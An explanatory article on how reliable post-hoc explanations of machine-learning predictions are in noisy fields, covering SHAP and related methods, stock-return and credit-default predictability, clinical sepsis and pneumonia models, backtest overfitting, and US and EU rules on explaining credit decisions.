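# Explanations of AI predictions in noisy fields: finance, clinical medicine and the reliability of post-hoc methods

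## What is a low signal-to-noise field, and what is a post-hoc explanation?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's output, produced by a separate method after the model is finished. The best-known methods give each input a number for its contribution to a prediction. For example, they might divide a loan applicant's estimated default risk into points for debt and points for income. Lenders, investors and hospitals apply these methods to models that are often wrong about individual cases, because the information available beforehand determines only a small part of the outcome. Statisticians say that fields with this limit on prediction have a low signal-to-noise ratio.

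In a noisy field, an explanation may misdescribe what the model computes, or it may describe the model correctly and still be wrong about the borrower, patient or market.

### Signal, noise and R²

Write an outcome as $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f(x)$ is the average outcome among cases with inputs $x$, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever those inputs leave unsettled. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the predictable part divided by the variance of the rest:

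$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}{\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

*Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) relates this ratio to R², the share of the variation in the outcome that a model's predictions account for. Even a forecaster who knew $f$ exactly could not predict $\varepsilon$, so the highest achievable R² is SNR/(1 + SNR). For this maximum R², SNR = R²/(1 − R²), so an R² of 50% corresponds to a ratio of 1, 20% to 0.25, and 1% to about 0.01.

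Hastie and colleagues objected to earlier simulations that had assumed signal-to-noise ratios between about 2 and 10. In their experience, an R² of 20% is typical for noisy observational data, and 2% would be huge for financial returns. Real models also fall short of the highest R² that the ratio allows. In one of their simulations, with 200 cases and 100 inputs, a ratio of 0.25 allowed an R² of at most 20%, but a well-tuned lasso (a regression that shrinks weak coefficients towards zero) reached only 10%.

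The usual measure of how well a model predicts a yes/no outcome, such as default or illness, is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, define it as the probability that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

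A model can have a respectable AUC even when individual outcomes are nearly unpredictable. Suppose half of a lender's customers have a 2% chance of default and the other half 10%, and a model places every customer in the correct group. No model could do better with the same information. Its AUC is 0.68, its R² is under 3%, and nine in ten of the customers it marks as risky repay.

"Weak signal" can also mean that many of the inputs are irrelevant, which the ratio does not measure. Adding a hundred columns of random numbers to a credit file leaves $f$, $\varepsilon$ and the ratio unchanged, but it makes $f$ much harder to find because some of those columns will match past defaults by chance. A field can have irrelevant inputs, noisy outcomes or both. *ChaosMining* (2024), a benchmark that tests explanation methods on artificial data, varies the two separately. Its standard setting has 100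 irrelevant inputs and very little noise in the outcome, which is nearly the reverse of the lender's situation above.

### How predictable are returns, defaults and illnesses?

Stock returns have both problems. Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2018), in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, fitted thirteen kinds of model to nearly 30,000 US stocks, using 920 inputs and data from 1957 to 2016. On the last thirty years of data, held out for testing, the tree-based models and neural networks reached a monthly R² of 0.33% to 0.40%, which implies a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.004. Averaging over many stocks cancels some of the noise, and the same families of model reached 1.08% to 1.80% for the S&P 500 index. Surplus inputs made the ordinary regressions much less accurate. Their R² was 0.16% with three well-chosen inputs and −3.46% with all 920, which is worse than forecasting zero for every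 stock in every month.

Figures this small can still be worth money. An investor who timed the S&P 500 with the neural-network forecasts would have achieved a Sharpe ratio (return per unit of risk) of 0.77, compared with 0.51 for holding the index throughout.

Lommers, El Harzli and Kim (2021), in *Confronting Machine Learning With Financial Research*, point out that the signal in financial markets is weak partly because traders compete away any pattern they can profit from, while fresh news and short-term trading keep the noise high. Bigger models have not overcome this at short horizons. Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, tested five general-purpose forecasting models, pretrained on large collections of time series, on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures at horizons from five minutes to two hours, under an analysis plan fixed in advance. None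 of the 160 combinations of model, input format, horizon and market beat a forecast of no price change. The predicted price levels correlated with the real ones at above 0.9996, but this does not show skill, because the no-change forecast scored higher still.

A low achieved R² does not prove that the signal is absent, however. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, show that a model with many inputs and few observations must fit some noise, and that this drags its measured R² below what the inputs could support in principle. They derive a correction,

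$$R^2_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{R^2_{\text{achieved}} + L}{1 + L},$$

where $L$ depends only on the inputs and grows as their number rises relative to the number of observations. By this bound US market returns are at least 20% predictable, against the 1% to 2% that the best models achieve at a monthly horizon. The derivation assumes that the noise is independent and identically distributed, which is a lot to assume of markets where calm and turbulent spells alternate. Still, a ratio computed from an achieved R² is best read as a lower bound. An explanation method, for its part, has only the fitted model to work on, with the 1% or 2% that it captured.

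Some markets are less noisy. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) reports an average out-of-sample R² above 30% for the electricity market it studies, whereas stock-return models generally stay below 1%.

Consumer default is easier to predict than stock returns. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the US research organisation FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) predicted default within twelve months on new accounts. A conventional logistic regression on credit bureau data had an AUC of 0.865, and a machine-learning model's AUC was 0.018 higher. Their sample leans towards borrowers with good credit.

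Some published results for loan default prediction are inflated. Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues (2026) warn that many public credit tables contain columns recorded after the event, such as the amount recovered from a defaulter. Their paper, *PaMIR*, presents a benchmark of 19 public default datasets from the credit-scoring company zypl.ai. A model trained on such columns has a high AUC that no lender could obtain on the day of the application, when those values are not yet known.

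In medicine, *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2023) distinguishes diagnosis, which detects a condition that is usually already present, from risk prediction, which concerns a future condition and is more subject to chance. Patel and colleagues pooled independent evaluations of the risk models that Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, offers to hospitals. The pooled AUC was 0.70 for the unplanned readmission model and 0.65 for the original model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

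Epic's second sepsis model is much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Yet with the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because the condition is uncommon. At the University of Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis, and the model flagged 25 of them. It also flagged 17% of the other 959, or 163 people. When each score was judged separately on whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% to 4% of alerts were correct, so a nurse who reads the reasons for an alert is usually reading about a false alarm.

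### How the explanation methods work

Official bodies define "explainability" and "interpretability" in conflicting ways. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model gave an output and "interpretability" for how it did so. They note that the US standards institute NIST uses the two terms the other way round. Here, an explanation is any account of a model's output, and an interpretable model is one simple enough to read directly. An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over a whole population.

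SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had proposed sharing a team's winnings by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could join. In SHAP the members are the inputs and the winnings are the prediction. Let $v(S)$ be the average prediction given only the inputs in the set $S$. With $n$ inputs in all, collected in the set $N$, input $i$ receives

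$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what input $i$ adds to the inputs already in $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$.

For example, a model that uses debt and income predicts an applicant's default risk as 10% when it has neither input, 14% with debt only, 12% with income only and 20% with both. Debt adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes after income, so its score is the average, 6. Income adds 2 points if it comes first and 6 if it comes after debt, so its score is 4. The two scores add up to the 10-point difference between the starting figure and the final prediction.

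The scores must add up in this way whether or not the prediction is right, because the formula doesn't use what the borrower later does. If the applicant's real risk were 12%, the model would be 8 points too high, and debt and income would still receive 6 and 4. For each input, the formula also sums over every possible set of the other inputs. In a model with 21 inputs, that is more than a million sets, so in practice the software samples them or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

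LIME, from 2016, treats the model as a black box and approximates its behavior near one case. It generates artificial cases by altering the applicant's details, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the cases closest to the real applicant. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. They depend on how the user defines "close" and on which artificial cases are randomly generated.

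Permutation importance is global, and unlike SHAP and LIME it uses the real outcomes. The analyst shuffles the values of one input, such as income, among the borrowers and measures how far the model's accuracy falls. If two inputs carry much the same information, shuffling one may reduce accuracy only a little because the other still supplies that information. Gu and colleagues used a similar method, setting one input to zero for every stock and recording the drop in R².

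Gradient saliency is the slope of the fitted model $f$'s output with respect to each input, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, for a given case. It suits neural networks, whose output changes smoothly, but fails on decision trees, whose output changes in steps. The slope can also mislead where the output has flattened out. If debt beyond some level no longer changes the predicted risk, the slope for debt is zero, even for an applicant whose debt accounts for most of the prediction.

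Integrated gradients deal with that by starting from a baseline case $x'$, for instance one with every input at zero, and adding up the slopes along the straight line from there to the actual case $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

These scores sum to the difference between the predictions for the case and the baseline, so a different baseline gives different scores.

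A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, and it includes no scores. If the lender's limit were 15%, the applicant above might learn that the same application with £3,000 less debt would have succeeded. Often several changes would work, perhaps a higher income or a smaller loan, and the method or the lender has to choose among them.

### Faithful to the model, true to the data

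All of these methods query a model. An explanation is faithful to the model if it describes what the model computes, and true to the data if it describes how the outcome really depends on the inputs.

The two can differ even within SHAP, depending on how it averages over the inputs outside $S$. Suppose a model uses only debt, predicting a 20% risk for people with high debt and 10% for people with low debt, and that high debt and low income always occur together. Half the population is in each group, so the starting figure is 15%. For an applicant with high debt, one version of SHAP fills in the missing debt figure at random from the whole population, and it gives debt 5 points and income none. This is faithful to the model, which doesn't use income. Another version fills in the debt figure from people with the same income. Income then reveals debt, so each input receives 2.5 points. This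 version respects the pattern in the data, but it credits an input that the model never uses. Neither version can show whether high debt or low income leads people to default, because they always occur together in these data.

Gu and colleagues rank recent price trends as the most important inputs, followed by liquidity and volatility, and find that the different models largely agree. They nevertheless describe the forecasts as "only measurements" that do not reveal economic mechanisms. The agreement is decent evidence about what the models rely on, but the rankings don't explain why those inputs are associated with higher returns.

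Noise widens the gap between explaining the model and explaining the world, because a model fitted to noisy data picks up chance patterns in its training sample, and a faithful explanation will include them along with the signal. A more readable model helps only with faithfulness. The first Epic sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model, and its inputs included antibiotics. Wong and colleagues list that choice among the likely reasons for its poor performance. An explanation that traced a patient's high score to an antibiotic order would have described the model correctly but told the doctor who wrote the order nothing new about the patient.

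## Why do people who work with noisy data ask for explanations?

Investors and doctors ask for a model's reasons even where no law requires them. Investors ask mainly because it takes years of results to tell whether a model works. Doctors ask because they have to decide about one patient, often with information the model doesn't have. In both fields, a model may also have learned a pattern that holds in past records but causes harm or losses when someone acts on it.

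### How long does a track record take?

Investors commonly judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by the volatility of that return. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, relate this ratio to the t-statistic, which measures how far an average lies from zero compared with what luck could produce. If returns are independent from one period to the next, then over $T$ years

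$$t \approx \mathrm{SR}_{\text{annual}} \times \sqrt{T}.$$

By convention a t-statistic of 1.96 counts as significant, because luck alone would produce a value that far from zero only one time in twenty. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, about what the S&P 500 earned in the test period of Gu and colleagues, reaches 1.96 after $(1.96/0.5)^2 \approx 15$ years. Even then, a strategy whose true ratio is 0.5 will fall short of the threshold about half the time, because its measured ratio will be below 0.5.

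Few investors will wait that long, so most rely on backtests, which simulate how a strategy would have performed in the past. The historical record is also short. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) count fewer than 700 months of high-quality data for US stocks in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*. Lommers and colleagues add that each financial series usually has only one history, and that the relationships in it change over time.

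### Why is a good backtest weak evidence?

A researcher can run thousands of backtests and show only the best. If $N$ independent, worthless strategies each have a probability $p$ of looking as good as the one shown, the probability that at least one of them does is $1-(1-p)^N$. For ten strategies and a $p$ of 5%, that is 40%. Harvey and Liu also consider a Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years. From a single test, it would be very strong evidence, with a $p$ of 0.0008. As the best of 200 attempts, it has a $p$ of 0.15 and is equivalent to a ratio of 0.32 from a single test.

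Combining inputs makes this worse. Robert Novy-Marx, an economist at the University of Rochester, found that a strategy built from the best $k$ of $n$ candidate signals is almost as biased as one that uses the single best of $n^k$. Picking the best three signals out of 20 therefore creates nearly as much bias as picking the best one out of 8,000.

Testing a strategy on later data does not always expose a chance pattern. Arnott and colleagues describe a strategy of buying companies with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and betting against those with U. It was found in data on New York stocks from 1963 to 1988 and did even better from 1989 to 2015. Over the whole period it earned nearly 6% a year above its benchmark with very little trading, and it gained almost 50% in the financial crisis. When there are thousands of letter combinations to choose from, some will do well in both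 periods by chance.

Statisticians can correct for the number of strategies tried. Harvey (2015) shows 200 series of random returns with a true average of zero. The best has a Sharpe ratio of about 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91, but none is significant after a correction for the 200 attempts. An investor who sees one backtest can't make this correction, because they don't know how many others the manager discarded. Harvey and Liu see the same problem in academic research. They cite at least 316 published factors, meaning company characteristics that supposedly predict returns, and warn that researchers may have tried thousands more.

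### What counts as a reason in finance?

Nobody would invest in the ticker strategy, because nobody can think of a reason it should work. Arnott and colleagues make it a rule that researchers should write down an economic hypothesis before they look at the data. Research Affiliates, the investment firm where Arnott works, also wants to know who is on the losing side of the trade, because a strategy can keep beating the market only if some class of investors is willing to keep losing. The CFA Institute Research Foundation's *Investment Model Validation*, a guide for practitioners, has a chapter on checking models against economic theory.

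Marcos López de Prado, who heads quantitative research at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, goes further in *Causal Factor Investing* (2022), where he considers the findings of factor research "likely false" without a causal theory. In *Causality and Factor Investing* (2025), he and Zoonekynd argue that correcting for the number of attempts is not enough, because a researcher can get the wrong answer from a single test by including the wrong inputs. The main danger they describe is the "collider", a variable that depends on both of the things whose relationship the researcher is measuring. Suppose a company enters an index if it is either cheap or growing fast. The expensive companies in the index will then tend to be the fast-growing ones, even if price and growth are unrelated across the whole market.

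Adding a collider to a model can improve its fit while reversing the sign of a coefficient. In López de Prado and Zoonekynd's example of a risk model for Chilean stocks, a growth factor has a coefficient of 0.08 and the regression explains about 10% of the variation. Adding earnings quality, which they class as a collider, raises this to 23% and changes the coefficient to −0.03. An analyst who chose the better-fitting model would get the direction of the growth effect wrong, and a faithful explanation of that model would show the same wrong direction.

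Their evidence is weaker than it looks. They list 26 such reversals, but these are 13 pairs with identical figures, and several of the coefficients are close to zero. A more serious problem is that they decide which variables are colliders by running an algorithm on daily returns and keeping any link that appears in at least a third of 85 risk models, so the causal structure meant to protect investors from noisy data is itself estimated from noisy data. According to a more moderate 2026 reply published by the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts, patterns are sometimes enough, mechanisms are sometimes necessary, and markets change in response to traders.

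These arguments all come from people who build, sell or study strategies. They are good evidence of why a professional would want a mechanism, but they don't measure how many investors want one.

### When a real pattern is dangerous

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard medical example of a harmful pattern, which comes from a US project of the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team was also testing a system that learned readable if-then rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

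This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent people with asthma home without the treatment that had made them low-risk. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the problem, because those with asthma had received the same care.

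The researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the pattern too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the networks to learn that pregnancy was protective. The team chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk but let them correct this by changing one weight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable additive model to 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original team had not recognised.

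Researchers discovered the asthma rule by reading a simpler model trained on the same data, not by explaining the neural network, though people often tell this story as an argument for explaining black boxes. They knew the rule was dangerous because doctors already knew that asthma makes pneumonia worse. Noise didn't cause the pattern, since more data would have made it clearer. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers, but not for decisions about treatment.

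### What do clinicians want to know?

Clinicians can't tell from a score alone whether it already takes into account what they know about a patient. Suppose an alarm goes off for a child in intensive care, and the nurse knows that the child's heart is racing because of a painful procedure a few minutes ago. The nurse can discount the alarm if the heart rate set it off, but not if falling blood pressure did.

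Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked about such situations in *What Clinicians Want*, an early interview study at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. They interviewed six intensive care clinicians and four emergency clinicians for 45 to 60 minutes each. They asked the intensive care clinicians to imagine an alarm for a cardiac arrest they did not expect, and the emergency clinicians to imagine a high-urgency score for a patient who seemed well.

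The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had produced the score, especially when it contradicted their own judgement. That would help them decide whether to order tests, go back to the bedside or intervene. They also wanted to be able to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, which Mesinovic et al. say they need to do even without a legal duty. One senior emergency clinician said "we are going to be nervous" if a model departed from the current protocol for no known reason.

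The clinicians wanted only some kinds of explanation. In intensive care there is no time to study similar past patients or counterfactuals. Knowing that age raised the score does not help if the next step is the same at any age. Many of the clinicians worried about alarm fatigue and asked for a measure of how certain the prediction is for each patient, so that the model could withhold alarms when certainty was low. SHAP and LIME do not provide this measure. The clinicians would accept an inaccurate model if they understood the reasons for its inaccuracy.

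This was a small study of people at one children's hospital, most of whom already knew something about machine learning. The tools were imaginary, and the interviewers asked directly whether a list of the top measurements would be useful, which encourages people to say yes. The study shows what clinicians expected to find helpful, but it did not test whether explanations improved their decisions.

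Some of the information clinicians ask for isn't in the model, so methods that only divide up the model's score can't supply it. *Informing clinical assessment by contextualizing post-hoc explanations of risk prediction models* (2023) starts from questions that clinicians might ask about predictions in type 2 diabetes and tries to answer them from authoritative medical sources that the prediction model never used.

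### Do noisy fields need more explanation than others?

*ChaosMining* claims that black-box models are often good enough for online images, videos and posts, while fields with a low signal-to-noise ratio demand a high level of explainability. It supports this only by citing a paper by Roscher and colleagues on machine learning for scientific discovery, where the aim is to learn about nature rather than to approve a loan or treat a patient. Lommers and colleagues argue that models in finance need more scrutiny because markets shift, extreme events are fairly common, and some of the uncertainty can't be measured.

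The comparison with images is convincing when evidence accumulates slowly. A fund manager has no check similar to the one for an image labeller, which anyone can test on 10,000 new pictures. If the labeller gets 90% of them right, its true accuracy on such pictures is almost certainly within one percentage point of 90%, and a person can see at a glance which labels are wrong.

Hospitals, however, are closer to the image labeller in this respect. Wong and colleagues had more than enough patients to measure the average performance of Epic's second sepsis model, even though most individual alerts were false. The case for explanations in medicine therefore has to rest on the needs of the clinician at the bedside and the risk of patterns like the asthma rule.

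### Can people tell a good reason from a bad one?

An explanation protects against bad patterns only if its reader can recognise them. Mesinovic and colleagues write that clinicians can often spot noise or wrong features in a model. This helps less if spurious patterns often seem reasonable too.

Suppose that ten of 1,000 investment strategies really work. A backtest passes eight of the ten and 5% of the rest, or about 50, so only 14% of the strategies that pass really work. An expert then reviews those that passed and accepts 90% of the working ones as plausible. If the expert also accepts half of the spurious ones, the share of accepted strategies that work rises to just 23%. If the expert accepts only a tenth of the spurious ones, it rises to 59%. If the expert accepts 90% of the spurious ones too, the share stays at 14%.

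Arnott and colleagues warn against making up an economic rationale after seeing the results, because they think such stories come easily and the opposite result might have produced the opposite story. Post-hoc explanations such as SHAP scores are computed after the model has found its patterns, so an analyst who reads an economic meaning into them is also making up a rationale after seeing the results. Arnott and colleagues are less worried about exploring data in medicine, where a clinical trial can then test the idea on new patients.

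Arnott and colleagues' own use of plausibility shows how much judgement it involves. Chordia, Goyal and Saretto searched 2.1 million stock strategies and found 17 that survived strict statistical and economic hurdles. One of them ranks companies by long-term debt issued minus redeemable preferred stock, divided by rental commitments four years ahead. Arnott and colleagues see little or no economic foundation in any of the 17. They may well be right, but they base this view on how peculiar the formulas are and give no later returns to confirm it.

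Outside knowledge is more useful for rejecting a pattern than for accepting one. Doctors could reject the asthma rule because it contradicted something they had good independent reason to believe. The same pneumonia model also showed the risk of death jumping at age 67, jumping again at 86 and falling after 100. Caruana and colleagues had no such knowledge to check these patterns against, though they could think of a possible explanation for each. People retire at around 65, and their insurance and activity change. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. Those who live past 100 may be unusually robust. The researchers admitted that they could not tell which of these details were real, and thought the fall after 100 was probably overfitting, since the data included very few people that old. They suggested retraining the model on a different sample of patients to see whether the jump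 at 86 persisted.

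## What must lenders, banks and insurers explain, and to whom?

Investors and doctors choose to ask for reasons, but lenders in the United States must by law give reasons to every applicant they turn down. EU law gives applicants a similar right. Bank supervisors instead want to know whether the bank understands and controls its own models.

A rule might require an explanation to be faithful to the model, true about the borrower, or useful to the reader. US credit law focuses mainly on faithfulness, while EU law also aims to make explanations understandable to the reader. None of the laws and guidelines below sets a measurable standard of accuracy for an explanation.

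### What must a US lender tell a rejected applicant?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1970s law against discrimination in lending, requires lenders to state their principal reasons for an "adverse action". That term covers refusing credit on the terms requested, closing an account or worsening its terms, and refusing a higher limit. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models* (2026) explains that under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors that the lender considered or the model scored.

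A lender must give the principal reasons for its decision, including any the applicant can't change, such as a past bankruptcy. Saying only that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" can be a complete reason. Official guidance discourages giving more than four or five reasons.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the decision relies on a credit report. The lender must then name the source of the data so that the applicant can dispute errors. It must also list the key factors that lowered any credit score it used. Insurers must also send a notice under this Act if they refuse cover or charge more because of a credit report.

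Regulation B therefore requires explanations to be faithful to the model, so lenders must report a factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. Suppose a model fitted to noisy data has learned, by chance, that people with three store cards default more often. A notice that lists the store cards would be legally accurate, even though the number of cards has no bearing on whether the applicant would have repaid. The notices do help people correct false data about themselves. Someone who is told they defaulted on a student loan they never had can have the record changed.

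Neither law specifies how lenders should measure whether a reason is accurate. Federal guidance doesn't explicitly mention usefulness to the reader, but some lenders aim for it, partly because clear letters lead to fewer complaints.

### How do attribution scores become reason codes?

With a traditional scorecard, the lender can read off how many points the applicant lost on each factor. With a more complex model, it needs another method to work this out. Some lenders used to fit a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs and take the reasons from that. According to FinRegLab, such stand-ins are now widely recognised as too inaccurate for notices. LIME also relies on a simple stand-in, though it fits a new one for each case. Lenders have increasingly moved to Shapley values, often using a version of SHAP designed for tree-based models, while those with neural networks tend to use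 integrated gradients.

The lender first picks a reference group, often its approved applicants. The method then takes the gap between the applicant's predicted risk and the group's average and divides it among the inputs. The lender assigns each input to a reason code, a short phrase for the notice, and adds up the shares of the inputs under each code. The notice lists the codes with the highest totals.

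FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant who is behind on several cards:

| Input | Applicant's value | Shapley value | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Late card payments |
| Late payments on retail cards, 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Late card payments |
| Late payments on bank cards, 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Late card payments |
| Late payments on retail cards, 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Late card payments |
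| Share of credit limit used today | 101% | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Share of credit limit used, six-month average | 99% | 0.10 | Credit use too high |
| Total unsecured debt | $124,058 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies in the last five years | 1 | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcy |

If the lender listed the top four inputs separately, its letter would give four versions of the same reason and leave out the bankruptcy. After grouping, late card payments total 0.7, credit use 0.2, and the other two reasons 0.1 each. The lender can add the scores because Shapley values, unlike those from some other attribution methods, are shares of one total.

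The lender decides how broad the groups are, and a group that is too broad can hide what the model did. A very narrow reason, such as "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", helps an applicant who has never missed a mortgage payment to spot an error. But it might lead another applicant to pay the mortgage first and fall behind on other debts, which could damage their score just as much.

The choice of reference group matters even when the model is simple. Official guidance lets lenders compare an applicant with the average of all applicants, or with those who scored at or just above the minimum for approval, and it accepts similar methods. Some lenders compare with the highest possible score instead. Take a made-up scorecard that adds points for payment history and for length of credit history:

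| | Payment history | Length of credit history | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 50 | 20 | |
| Average of all applicants | 70 | 30 | Payment history (20 against 10) |
| Average of those who just passed | 60 | 40 | Length of history (20 against 10) |
| Highest possible | 100 | 50 | Payment history (50 against 30) |

The first reason changes with the comparison, even for the same applicant and model, so the "principal" reason can be unclear even when anyone can read the scorecard. For a model that only adds points, SHAP would calculate the same shortfalls. Both reasons would fit into one letter here, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant sees at all.

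A stated reason can also be wrong when risk does not rise steadily with a feature. Models often learn that people who use very little of their available credit are riskier than people who use a moderate amount. The reason "credit use too high" is then false for an applicant whose use was too low, even if SHAP correctly identified credit use as the problem. A lender can write separate reasons for high and low use, or force the model to always treat higher use as riskier, which may make its predictions worse.

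The law sets no metric for checking the reasons, so lenders devise their own tests. In one that FinRegLab describes, the lender takes a rejected applicant and replaces all the values behind one reason with those of an applicant chosen at random from the best. It then checks that the predicted risk falls and that the reason drops down the list. For instance, if the applicant above had a clean card record, late payments would disappear from the letter. The lender repeats this with other good applicants and for the other reasons. It can also test reasons that were left out of the letter, to see whether changing any of them would have lowered the predicted risk more.

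The last step is the most demanding. Replacing a poor value with an excellent one will lower the predicted risk for almost any factor the model uses, so passing the first part is little evidence that the letter lists the *main* reasons. FinRegLab acknowledges that the test provides no perfect ground truth, since several related inputs may reflect the same risk, and it sets no pass mark. The test also measures only how the model's score changes, so the store-card pattern would pass easily.

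### What did the CFPB say about complex models?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. The first, Circular 2022-03, covered models so opaque that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. According to Law360's *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services*, the CFPB would probably have found that using such a tool for credit decisions violates ECOA. In a footnote, the bureau added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, but it did not say how.

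In the second, Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the checklist in its sample forms when the listed reasons did not accurately or specifically identify the real ones. For example, if a model rejected an applicant because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not be enough. Lenders had to disclose the real factors even when these might surprise the applicant.

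The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew 67 documents at once. In the official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau cites the burden that guidance places on companies and its plans to reduce enforcement. It doesn't criticise either circular's guidance on explanations, and it describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". In the meantime, it does not intend to prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance.

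The law still requires lenders to give reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which represents borrowers' interests, points out that the withdrawal left the statutes, the regulations and their official interpretations unchanged. It expects courts to keep using the reasoning in the withdrawn documents where they find it persuasive. A lender that can't say why its model rejected someone therefore still risks breaking the law, though the CFPB is less likely to pursue it. The main loss for post-hoc methods is the footnote on validation, since Regulation B has no equivalent that mentions these methods.

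The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The bureau narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, and removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because it hurt a protected group more than others. None of the three concerns the rules on adverse action notices.

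Opponents are challenging the changes in court. One case, in the District of Columbia, seeks to overturn the rule (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case on 29 October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

The effects test let a group of applicants challenge a model by its results, without knowing how it worked. With the test removed, they need more evidence of why the lender acted as it did, and the notice is one of the few pieces they receive. It is weak evidence for this purpose, because even a faithful list of factors doesn't show whether one of them, such as length of residence, is a proxy for race.

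### What can an applicant in the EU ask for?

In the EU, the main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15 lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice settled much of what this means for credit. The first, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that supplies scores to lenders. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that the lender made the decision. A credit bureau can therefore owe an explanation to someone who has never been its customer.

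The second case, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. On 27 February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

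This standard requires an explanation to be both faithful to the model and useful to the reader. The Court didn't say how closely a simplified account has to match the model. It ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. So at least someone other than the lender sees the details, which doesn't happen with a US notice.

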